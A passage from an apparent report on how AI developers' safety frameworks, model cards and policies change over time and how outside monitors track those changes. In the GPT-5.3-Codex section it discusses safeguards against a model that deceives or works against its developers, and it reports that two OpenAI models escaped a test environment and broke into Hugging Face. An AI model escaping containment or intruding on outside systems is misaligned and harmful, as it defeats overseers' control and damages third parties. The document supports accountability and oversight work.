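- The test has become irrelevant, for example because every recent model gets a perfect score.
- The developer published the result in another document.

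A document that the model card doesn't mention is easy to overlook. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and counted usage policies for 21.2% of them. It did not count the policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up another 19.2%, because neither their cards nor their licenses refer to it. Counting that policy would have raised the share to about 40%.

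A coding scheme should also catch partial losses, where the developer still mentions a test but publishes less about it. For each risk, a coder can record the five elements below. The last two columns show a hypothetical pair of cards.

| Element | What counts | Older card | Newer card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reported | The developer names a test for this risk | Yes | Yes |
| Method described | A reader can tell what the task was and how the developer ran it | Yes | No |
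| Result given | The card has a figure, or a finding set against a threshold | Yes | No, only "low concern" |
| External tester named | The card identifies the organization and what it tested | No | Yes |
| Comparison with previous model | The card gives both models' results on the same test | Yes | No |

A checklist that recorded only whether the developer tests for biological risk would show no change here. The five codes show that the newer text names an outside tester but no longer gives the method, the result or the comparison.

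For each loss, the coder then records whether the information moved, the test stopped being relevant, or the loss is unexplained. The coder should default to "unexplained" and write "dropped" only if the developer confirms that it stopped the practice, since the card alone cannot show that.

A coder comparing model cards has to match passages by subject, because headings vary too much to work well for matching. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names.

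Establishing that something is missing also takes a second search. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI agent both looked for six companies' disclosures on 100 topics. On average, the agent found more on 13 topics per company, and the people found more on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people had to check its finds.

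Many older model cards probably contain little risk information that a later edit could remove. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Five named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

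### Following the links in a card

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), a study of 26 models that write code, found that comparing only model cards can get the direction of change wrong. The study was about ethical sourcing, which covers matters such as consent, wages and energy use, but the information a safety tracker needs is also spread across documents.

Xu and colleagues collected each model's card and the documents it linked to directly, such as technical papers, dataset descriptions and code repositories. This gave them 77 documents for the 26 models from 10 publishers. For each of 20 topics, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether it mentions the topic to whether it provides something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. A document's score on a topic was the number of consecutive "yes" answers, from 0 to 5, and each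 model received the highest score among its documents.

They then compared consecutive releases in the same model family and counted every change of three or more points on a topic.

| Documents read | Mean score | Large improvements | Large declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 1.77 | 7 | 14 |
| Cards and linked documents | 2.82 | 16 | 7 |

The mean rose partly because the method takes the best score across documents, and reading more documents can raise that score but not lower it. The reversal is more informative, since the extra documents could have raised the older release's score as easily as the newer one's. Someone who read only the cards would have concluded that disclosure was mostly getting worse, but the linked documents showed mostly improvements.

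Following the links also revealed declines in disclosure that don't appear in the cards. None of the four OLMo model cards gives carbon emissions, so comparing them shows no change. But the technical reports give 69.78 tons for the first OLMo and about 154 tons for OLMo 2, while the report for OLMo 3 gives no figure.

Some links led to evidence about the wrong model. The StarCoder2-15B card links to a paper that gives emissions figures only for two smaller versions, but the scoring credited those figures to the 15B model. The code repositories linked from two Qwen cards now describe the later Qwen3 models. Two of the 16 improvements came from a paper about a different DeepSeek model, though without them improvements still lead 14 to seven. A tracker should save the linked documents when a model comes out and check which model each one describes.

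People tracking safety commitments could copy the study's baseline. Xu and colleagues compared the cards for different sizes of the same release, where little should have changed, and found large differences in 1.4% of comparisons, compared with 6.6% for cards from consecutive releases. If trackers found differences within a release as large as those between releases, they would have little reason to interpret the latter as a change of practice.

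The reversal may be smaller for the biggest developers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, so it may already contain much of what a smaller developer would put in a separate paper. The scoring is also inexact. Two people gave the same score to 79% of a shared sample, and the language model matched the people on 69%.

### What can change after release

A developer can edit a model card after publishing it. A tracker should record these edits separately from differences between cards, because a new model or a new set of tests doesn't explain them. This requires saving a copy of the card on release day and later comparing it with the published version, as with the frameworks that developers replaced without changing the label.

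Later edits can have innocent causes. The card for Code Llama 34B reports 65.3 tons of emissions for nine models, while the technical paper reports 228.55 tons for 12, because Meta updated the paper after adding larger models. A developer may also have promised an edit. The StarCoder2 paper states that an emissions estimate for the 15B model will follow, but Xu and colleagues found none in the paper or the card. A tracker who never rereads a document after its release would not know whether the developer had kept such a promise.

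The model can also change while its card stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies whether outsiders can tell when this happens. It uses "silent update" to mean an undisclosed change to the system that affects how it behaves for users, whereas Zhu's silent revisions are changes to a policy's text.

One study scored nine companies that offer models through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Its 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, retirement of old models, safety tests, and whether outsiders can repeat or monitor tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the total scores for comparing model cards.

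| What the company publishes or makes possible | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons with earlier releases | 6 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety document that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that users get the version tested | 0 of 9 |
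| A usage policy linked to a specific model version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated version produced them, although customers can request one, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models, with ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Anthropic is the only company that names the exact version tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Anthropic says it tested the final released version of Opus 4.7, though some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

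The two zeros in the table mean that an outsider could not rule out from public information that a company had secretly replaced a tested model, not that any company did so. Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample for every question on which all nine companies scored zero, which makes those findings stronger than the total scores. One person did the scoring and a coauthor audited the evidence, so there is no measure of how often two independent scorers would agree.

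A comparison of two model cards should include each model's exact name and test date wherever the developer gives them. Without these, someone tracking changes can compare what the cards report but cannot assume either one describes the model now in use.

### Automated scores and yearly indexes

Scoring every card by hand is slow, so Mamirov and colleagues automated it for their Atlas. For each item on a checklist, their system searches the web for documentation. Three language models then label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release.

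The published study covers a single point in time, though the researchers plan to track changes between versions. If they repeat it, the search results could change even if the developer's documents haven't. A rerun might find a page that the first search missed and wrongly record an improvement. Saving every page the system retrieves would let a tracker check for this.

There is also little evidence yet that the scores are accurate. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human coders, and three models can make the same mistake. They describe the checklist as having 23 subsections but list 36, which makes it harder for another team to reproduce the scores.

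xAI illustrates how much the choice of method matters. It is among the highest scorers in the Atlas, at about 80%, but Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100 in the same month, December 2025. Part of the gap comes from what each project covers. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, while Wan and colleagues also score topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. They also scored the older Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1. Without human codes for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap is error.

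#### When an index changes its questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators as they were, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but with so many indicators changed, the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became less transparent.

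Some of the derived indicators are stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose the point.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The nine that were also scored in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, so the new companies account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

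The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, companies had used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Mistral did not submit one in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Not taking part may explain some of that fall, even if Mistral withdrew nothing it had already published.

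Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind when they compare the 2025 average with the much higher 2024 average. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. Their agreement shows that they applied the 2025 rules consistently, but not that the 2025 scores are comparable with those from 2024.

Individual disclosures provide firmer evidence of decline than the average does. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. To measure an overall trend, a tracker could compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, or rescore the old disclosures under the new rules.

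### Policy statements on web pages

A tracker has to create the version history for promises on web pages itself, by saving each page and a screenshot of it at regular intervals. It can also ask the Internet Archive to save the page at the same time, as independent evidence of the date.

Before comparing two captures of a page, a program can remove menus, footers and news boxes, and standardize spaces and quotation marks. It should keep even one-word edits, as well as links within the policy text, since a developer can change a promise by linking to a different document.

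If a promise appears in an archived copy from March 3 but not in the next copy, from March 20, the developer removed it between those dates. A tracker should report that range instead of dating the change to March 20. A "last updated" line can narrow the range, but the developer may not have updated that line after a small edit.

Changes are easier to miss when archived copies are further apart. When current documentation was not enough, Abraham and Bucknall used archived copies from twelve, six, three and one month before they scored the companies. That schedule is reasonable for checking whether a changelog existed, but it would miss a sentence that a company removed and restored between two copies.

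#### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google published AI principles that included four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Google said at the time that it would continue to work with governments and armed forces in other areas.

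On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a new set that has no list of forbidden applications. Comparing the two texts gives a different result for each part:

- **Removed:** the promises not to build weapons or abusive surveillance. The new principles have no equivalent for either.
- **Weakened:** the promise about international law and human rights. Google now promises appropriate human oversight to align its work with those principles, where it had once ruled out a class of technologies.
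- **Kept in substance:** the test that benefits should substantially outweigh risks, which was already in the 2018 text.

Before recording the weapons pledge as removed, a coder should check whether it moved to another policy. Google has a separate policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, but that policy restricts what customers may do with a model, so it cannot replace a pledge about what Google itself will build.

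The old wording is easy to find because Google left its 2018 announcement online and added a note directing readers to the new principles. The principles page itself showed only the new text.

#### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, which OpenAI calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, links to a copy whose web address includes the date. The Spec has no conventional version number, but the dated address makes it much easier to track than Google's principles.

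The usual codebook fits OpenAI's Model Spec poorly. The Spec mostly describes what the model should do, so OpenAI is rarely the grammatical subject and a strict coder would exclude nearly every sentence. The verbs also don't reliably show how firmly a rule applies, because the Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users cannot override root-level rules, but they can explicitly override user-level ones, and context alone can override a guideline. A tracker should therefore record each rule's level as well as its wording.

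A raw text comparison would be noisy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Many sentences would show up as changed because of that edit alone, so it makes sense to replace both names with the same placeholder before comparing the texts.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions. He found that OpenAI had kept its red lines (its firmest limits) and had left the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally the same. He considers the new Spec similar overall to the old one in philosophy and practice.

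The clearest loss is the detailed style guidance, much of which OpenAI has now retired, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described sections on a warm, empathetic default tone and on formatting and delivery. Losing rules about bullet points matters little for safety, but Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not regard as matters of style. Few people who read only that OpenAI had retired "style guidance" would guess that it included those sections, whether or not they affected safety.

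OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to control and communicate the side effects of its actions. OpenAI lowered this rule from root level to user level, so users can now override it. A search for deleted text could miss this weakening, but OpenAI lists it in the changelog. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, but he consulted Claude Opus and reports its assessment that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

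OpenAI also added a root-level rule on the same subject. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This rule is stricter than a user-level one, but it covers a different point, since a model can take side effects seriously and still let a user accept them. A coder should therefore record one weakening and one addition.

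## Public monitors and what they record

Several organizations track AI companies' documents and publish what they find, and the companies also keep their own records. None of these sources fully records how safety commitments change. Some cover safety frameworks but report only selected changes, while others save every edit but mostly cover privacy policies and terms of service.

### The Midas Project's trackers

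The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Its staff research each case and sometimes question the company. For example, Gallagher reports that when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 in February 2026, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied.

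Gallagher presents Watchtower cases about four companies, and only Anthropic's is about changed documents. The cases against Google and xAI are about whether the companies followed unchanged wording, and the one against OpenAI is about what the wording meant.

Changes to a framework and violations of it need different evidence. Anyone with both versions of a framework can check a change. Checking a violation requires knowing what the company did, much of which happens in private, and the company may dispute the allegation. A combined count would mean little, because how often a company edits its framework doesn't show whether it follows it. A tracker that records both should list them separately and print the company's reply next to each allegation.

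The Midas Project also campaigns. It says it works to "counter corporate propaganda" and raise awareness of corner-cutting. Its campaigning doesn't make its findings wrong, but readers should check the passages it relies on.

Its other relevant project, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, graded the sixteen companies that had promised at the 2024 summit to publish a framework by February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The UN telecommunications agency ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions the tracker, so a small nonprofit's assessment can reach a wide audience. The grades measure how well companies met the deadline, and some are now out of date. xAI, for instance, had published only a draft at the deadline.

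### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was the first the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework attaches several safeguards to that rating, including protection against a model that deceives or works against its developers during heavy internal use. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without this protection and so broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

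OpenAI replied in a note in the model's system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High rating for cybersecurity always requires safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of that ability, and it promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions of the framework.

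Other parts of the card weaken this defense. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also writes that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, this improvement does not prove that the model had crossed any threshold, and the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact, but it states that this would not be adequate protection against the risk in question.

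Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune later changed the article's headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

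The critics have the better argument about the text, since OpenAI concedes that a reader could interpret it their way. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke the law, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

The case also shows why a tracker needs a third list, for published interpretations. The framework was still dated April 15, 2025, so comparing versions would have revealed no change. But OpenAI had announced a narrower reading of its own rule in another document. If the next version adds the autonomy condition, a coder who follows Zhu's codebook would record a weakening, while OpenAI would probably call it a clarification. An entry from February 2026 would let readers see when the narrower reading first appeared.

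The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). He also thought the models met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity on a plain reading, but acknowledged that this could be disputed because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack might not qualify.

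The following month, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### METR's index and reports

METR's index of published frameworks has fields for the dates each company published and last updated its framework. METR states that listing a document does not imply endorsement.

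METR also compares the frameworks in successive editions of *Common Elements*. The December 2025 edition covers twelve frameworks. The first edition, from August 2024, seems to have covered three, since METR still refers to "all three policies" in the December 2025 summary. METR's researchers check each framework for nine elements. In December 2025, they found that eleven of the twelve developers had committed to protecting model weights, but only seven had committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

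These counts don't show most weakenings, because an element counts as present whether the developer "will" do something or "may" do it. The quotations are more useful because METR prints long passages from each framework, usually with page numbers. The December 2025 edition therefore preserves wording from versions that Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have since replaced.

### Automated services

ConductAtlas automatically captures 789 documents from 343 online platforms every day, according to its *How the archive is captured and verified*. It hashes each capture and compares the texts if the hash has changed. Claude models then classify the clauses and grade their severity by how much they affect users. The service keeps the original files, gives each record a permanent identifier and publishes a log of corrections.

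ConductAtlas is well designed as an archive, but it has little coverage of safety frameworks. Its *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms, yet the ten latest changes in its feed in mid-October 2026 all concerned privacy policies, terms of service or usage policies. Google DeepMind's entry had one document, no analyzed clauses and the label "Monitoring pending". *Policy Drift Analysis*, also from ConductAtlas, counts three significant changes by Anthropic over eight months of monitoring from March 2026, all to its privacy and usage policies. In the same period, Anthropic put four new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect.

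ConductAtlas produces many false alarms for the safety documents it does watch. Its *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* reports "20 important changes" between July and September 2026, but at least 14 affected only the page title or links to other articles. ConductAtlas also recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that only swapped one link. It rated these changes low in severity, so a reader could filter them out.

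A missed change would be a bigger problem. The GPT-5 document that ConductAtlas captured has only 13 sentences, which suggests that ConductAtlas tracks the short page that introduces the card. If so, OpenAI could edit the card itself without triggering an alert.

ConductAtlas' *Preparedness Framework Risk Rating*, from July 2026, wrongly gives GPT-5 a "medium" rating for several risks, including biological weapons and persuasion. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treats the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as "High" for biology and chemistry. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had also dropped the "medium" level and, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, moved persuasion out of the framework.

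The record shows the rating in quotation marks, as an excerpt from the card. According to a note on the same page, the captured file was cut short and the exact wording "could not be extracted". The page also shows a check mark for a verified hash, but the hash covers the stored file, not the analysis. Searching the file for the supposed quotation would have caught the error.

A second automated service, Open Terms Archive, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. It runs the collection from Bremen, and a research group at the city's university reuses the data. The collection focuses on how providers regulate the use of their products, so safety frameworks fall outside its main purpose. But Open Terms Archive invites contributors to add documents, and adding a dozen frameworks would probably take less work than building a new monitor.

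### Developers' own records

The companies that signed *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also promised that if their approach evolves, they will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". The pledge doesn't specify a format, and the companies' records of their changes vary a lot.

Anthropic keeps the fullest records of its changes. Its version page has old versions, redlines and dated notes on what changed. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous text in a changelog. Its promise to keep the policy online covers only the current version, although it has kept the old ones up too.

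A reader needs both the notes and the changelog, because a note can leave out a commitment that was dropped. In the note on version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic reports a new commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog, but not the note, shows that this replaced an older commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below.

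Anthropic uses a better format for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. When it completes or "meaningfully" modifies a goal, it moves the old version to *Previous goals* (2026), which gives the goal's original wording, target date and status. One entry is a goal to build world-class internal red-teaming by January 1, 2027. Anthropic marked it completed on October 6, 2026 and took it off the roadmap thirteen days later. Because the entry keeps the original wording, readers can judge whether Anthropic met the goal as first written.

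The archive still depends on Anthropic's judgment of which changes are meaningful. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious on the grounds that it can't carry them out. It also redacts parts of the public roadmap, so outsiders can't see every change.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft published itemized lists of changes with their latest framework revisions. These summaries leave out many material changes, and if a company has taken down the old text, readers have to find it elsewhere. AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, has a copy of OpenAI's beta framework (OpenAI, 2023), which the company later replaced.

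| Monitor or record | What it covers | How it finds changes | Who judges them | Old text | Latest dated material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Safety policies of major developers | Staff research | The Midas Project | Analyses of selected cases | 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Sixteen companies' promises to publish a framework | Staff review | The Midas Project | Grades instead of versions | February 2025 |
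| METR's index and reports | Twelve frameworks | Staff comparison | METR | Quoted passages | December 2025 |
| ConductAtlas | Mainly terms and privacy policies | Daily automated capture | Claude models | Saved copies | October 2026 |
| Open Terms Archive | 56 documents from 12 AI services | Automated capture twice a day | Left to users | Saved copies | Running since November 2025 |
| Anthropic's version page and changelog | The RSP | Anthropic logs its own edits | Anthropic | Earlier versions and some redlines | July 2026 |
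| Anthropic's goal archive | Former roadmap goals | Anthropic logs its own edits | Anthropic | Original wording of each goal | October 2026 |
| Other developers' changelogs | Each company's own framework | The company lists its edits | The company | Summaries of changes | April 2026 |

None of these monitors appears to publish an error rate, so the table has no column for it. ConductAtlas acknowledges that its automated classification makes errors but gives no figures.

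### What the monitors miss

Much of the close reading depends on a few people. *AI Lab Watch* stopped updating in September 2025, and nobody has to replace a volunteer who moves on. Some of the best comparisons are one-off posts, such as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which welcomes the new research categories in version 2 and credits OpenAI with fixing a "deeply confused" approach to misuse. It also lists what the framework still lacks, such as a way of reporting security incidents. Automated services can't supply this sort of judgment, so it depends on experts having the time and interest to write.

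They also tend to write about changes that make a good story. The cases Gallagher describes involve new models or well-known promises. A two-word deletion such as Meta's "match or" is much harder to write about. A company's absence from the news therefore doesn't show that its text is stable. A monitor could address this by publishing an entry for every revision, even if it found nothing important.

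Coverage is weakest outside the United States. ConductAtlas describes its coverage as "US-primary" and its analysis as more reliable for platforms under US law, and Open Terms Archive's collection is only in English. This is partly because some developers elsewhere have no framework to compare. Five of the six signatories that METR lists without one are based in China, France or the United Arab Emirates. A monitor could still follow their model cards and policy pages, but would need people who can read the original languages.

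The monitors also can't easily combine their work. METR quotes passages by page number, the Midas Project writes essays about cases, and ConductAtlas assigns identifiers that nobody else uses. A shared record would need only a few fields, such as the document, both version dates, the old and new passages, a judgment of whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and the part of the company's account that mentions the change. Zhu's released data already include most of these.

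Agreed records would also make it possible to estimate the monitors' error rates. Someone could compare each monitor's records with a complete hand-coded list of changes for one revision to see how many it missed, and check a sample of its alerts for false alarms. Until somebody does this, the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Whether criticism discourages specific promises

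A serious objection to logging broken promises is that it can penalize companies for making specific promises. A company that promises to run a certain test every three months can publicly break that promise, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break publicly. If critics mainly punish visible failures, companies will learn to promise less. A company that keeps most of its demanding commitments could also look worse than one that never made any.

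Anthropic's history lends this some support. In October 2024, it disclosed on its version page that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Although no outsider had shamed it for this small miss, the company responded by extending the interval to six months. It argued that rushed tests were of lower quality and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility".

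xAI's experience also fits. A week after it set its limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Watchtower listed this as a violation, which it could do only because xAI had published a number. xAI later dropped the number, but it may have had other reasons, and there is no evidence that the criticism caused the change.

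The Midas Project argues that companies already benefit from making promises. When the Seoul tracker came out, its program manager, Jimmy Pham, said that governments and civil society should stop companies from enjoying the "reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. If nobody checks, a company can get credit for making a specific promise and then ignore it.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic expects that missing its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly". This reputational incentive can only work if somebody notices the failure.

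Critics can also penalize vagueness directly. The Seoul tracker faulted companies across the board for vague risk thresholds, so a company could not earn a good grade by writing commitments too vague to break. Commercial pressure would push companies to loosen their commitments even without a watchdog, as Gallagher argues, so criticism may have a small effect by comparison.

The objection applies less to a log of changed text, because the log also records when a company drops a promise in order to avoid future accusations. But a log that records only dropped promises still makes companies that promised little, such as Cohere, look better than they should. Publishing the number of specific, checkable commitments in each version alongside the changes would show which companies had taken the risk of making them.

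## A contested revision: Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The company explained the rewrite at length and took on several new duties, but it also gave up its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Readers of the same texts disagreed about whether Anthropic was adapting to experience or backing out of its commitments.

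### The old and new text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are sets of security and deployment measures. ASL-2 was the baseline, and more dangerous models required ASL-3 or higher. The table compares three commitments from Version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and gives Zhu's codes.

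| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations that depend on competitors | Weakened, announced |
| Delete model weights | "In the security context, we will delete model weights" | No counterpart | Removed, announced |
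| Watch list | "We will also maintain a list of capabilities" that may need more than ASL-2 | No counterpart | Removed, silent |

The pause sentence had little remaining effect by 2026, because it covered only ASL-3 security and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The loss of the general promise behind it mattered more. Anthropic had described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It had also promised to specify the safeguards for each higher threshold before training a model that reached it. In version 3.0, Anthropic presents the safeguards for those higher thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

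The old promise was always conditional, though. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

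Before Version 3.0, the safeguards applied unless a competitor's behavior gave Anthropic a reason to relax them. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has catastrophic risk under control. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. In those cases Anthropic is now free to continue, whereas the earlier promise would have stayed in force.

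Anthropic had also softened the pause before. In 2023, it committed to pause scaling whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Zhu matches that sentence to one in version 2.0, from 2024, in which the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and codes the change as a silent weakening. Reading this as the end of the pause would be a little harsh, since version 2.2 has the same sentence and, just below it, the promise to pause training.

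Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights as a last resort if it could not secure the model even with interim measures. Zhu counts the removal of this promise as announced, which is generous, because someone who read only the announcement would not learn that the promise had ever existed.

The watch list had one entry, cyber operations. Anthropic had promised to consult experts, test whether its models could enhance or automate destructive attacks, and document any salient results. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 covers cyberattacks. Anthropic dropped the list the same month OpenAI first treated one of its models as "High" for cybersecurity.

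The weapons thresholds also used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The RSP no longer includes Anthropic's promise to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic's announcement post mentions neither change. A companion document may include some of the missing material, so a coder would have to check it before recording either commitment as removed.

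### What the coding found

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2. Anthropic left nine materially unchanged, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 56. Those 56 are 93% of the 60 existing commitments that it materially changed. It also added 26 commitments, making 86 material changes in total. Of these, 58 (67%) are silent on the strict reading and 27 (31%) on the lenient one.

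Anthropic was clearer about what it had added than about what it had loosened. Zhu's figures imply that 12 of the 26 additions are silent on the strict reading, compared with 43 of the 56 weakenings. Three of the four strengthenings are also silent, so the difference depends more on whether a commitment was new than on whether the change strengthened or weakened the policy.

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but the entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long. In it, Anthropic calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement post for a summary. The post explains the reasoning well, but it is organized around three new features of the policy, and readers could not tell from it what had happened to the other commitments.

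Some of the additions are substantial:

- **Risk Reports:** Anthropic will publish one every three to six months. Each must cover all public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly more risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.
- **External review:** Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly.
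- **Approval from above:** If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.
- **Frontier Safety Roadmap:** Anthropic will publish goals for improving its safeguards and report whether it meets them.

Counting all 26 additions as strengthenings would lower the share of weakenings from 93% to 65%. This seems too favorable to version 3.0, because the additions serve different purposes from the promises they replaced. For example, Anthropic must publish a roadmap, but it calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". The Risk Reports also replace earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards, which Anthropic had promised to summarize publicly whenever it deployed a model.

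However, a count doesn't measure how valuable one good report might be. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to publish an overall judgment of whether its models' benefits justified their risks, and a company that has to write one every few months may find it harder to avoid the question.

### Anthropic's case for the change

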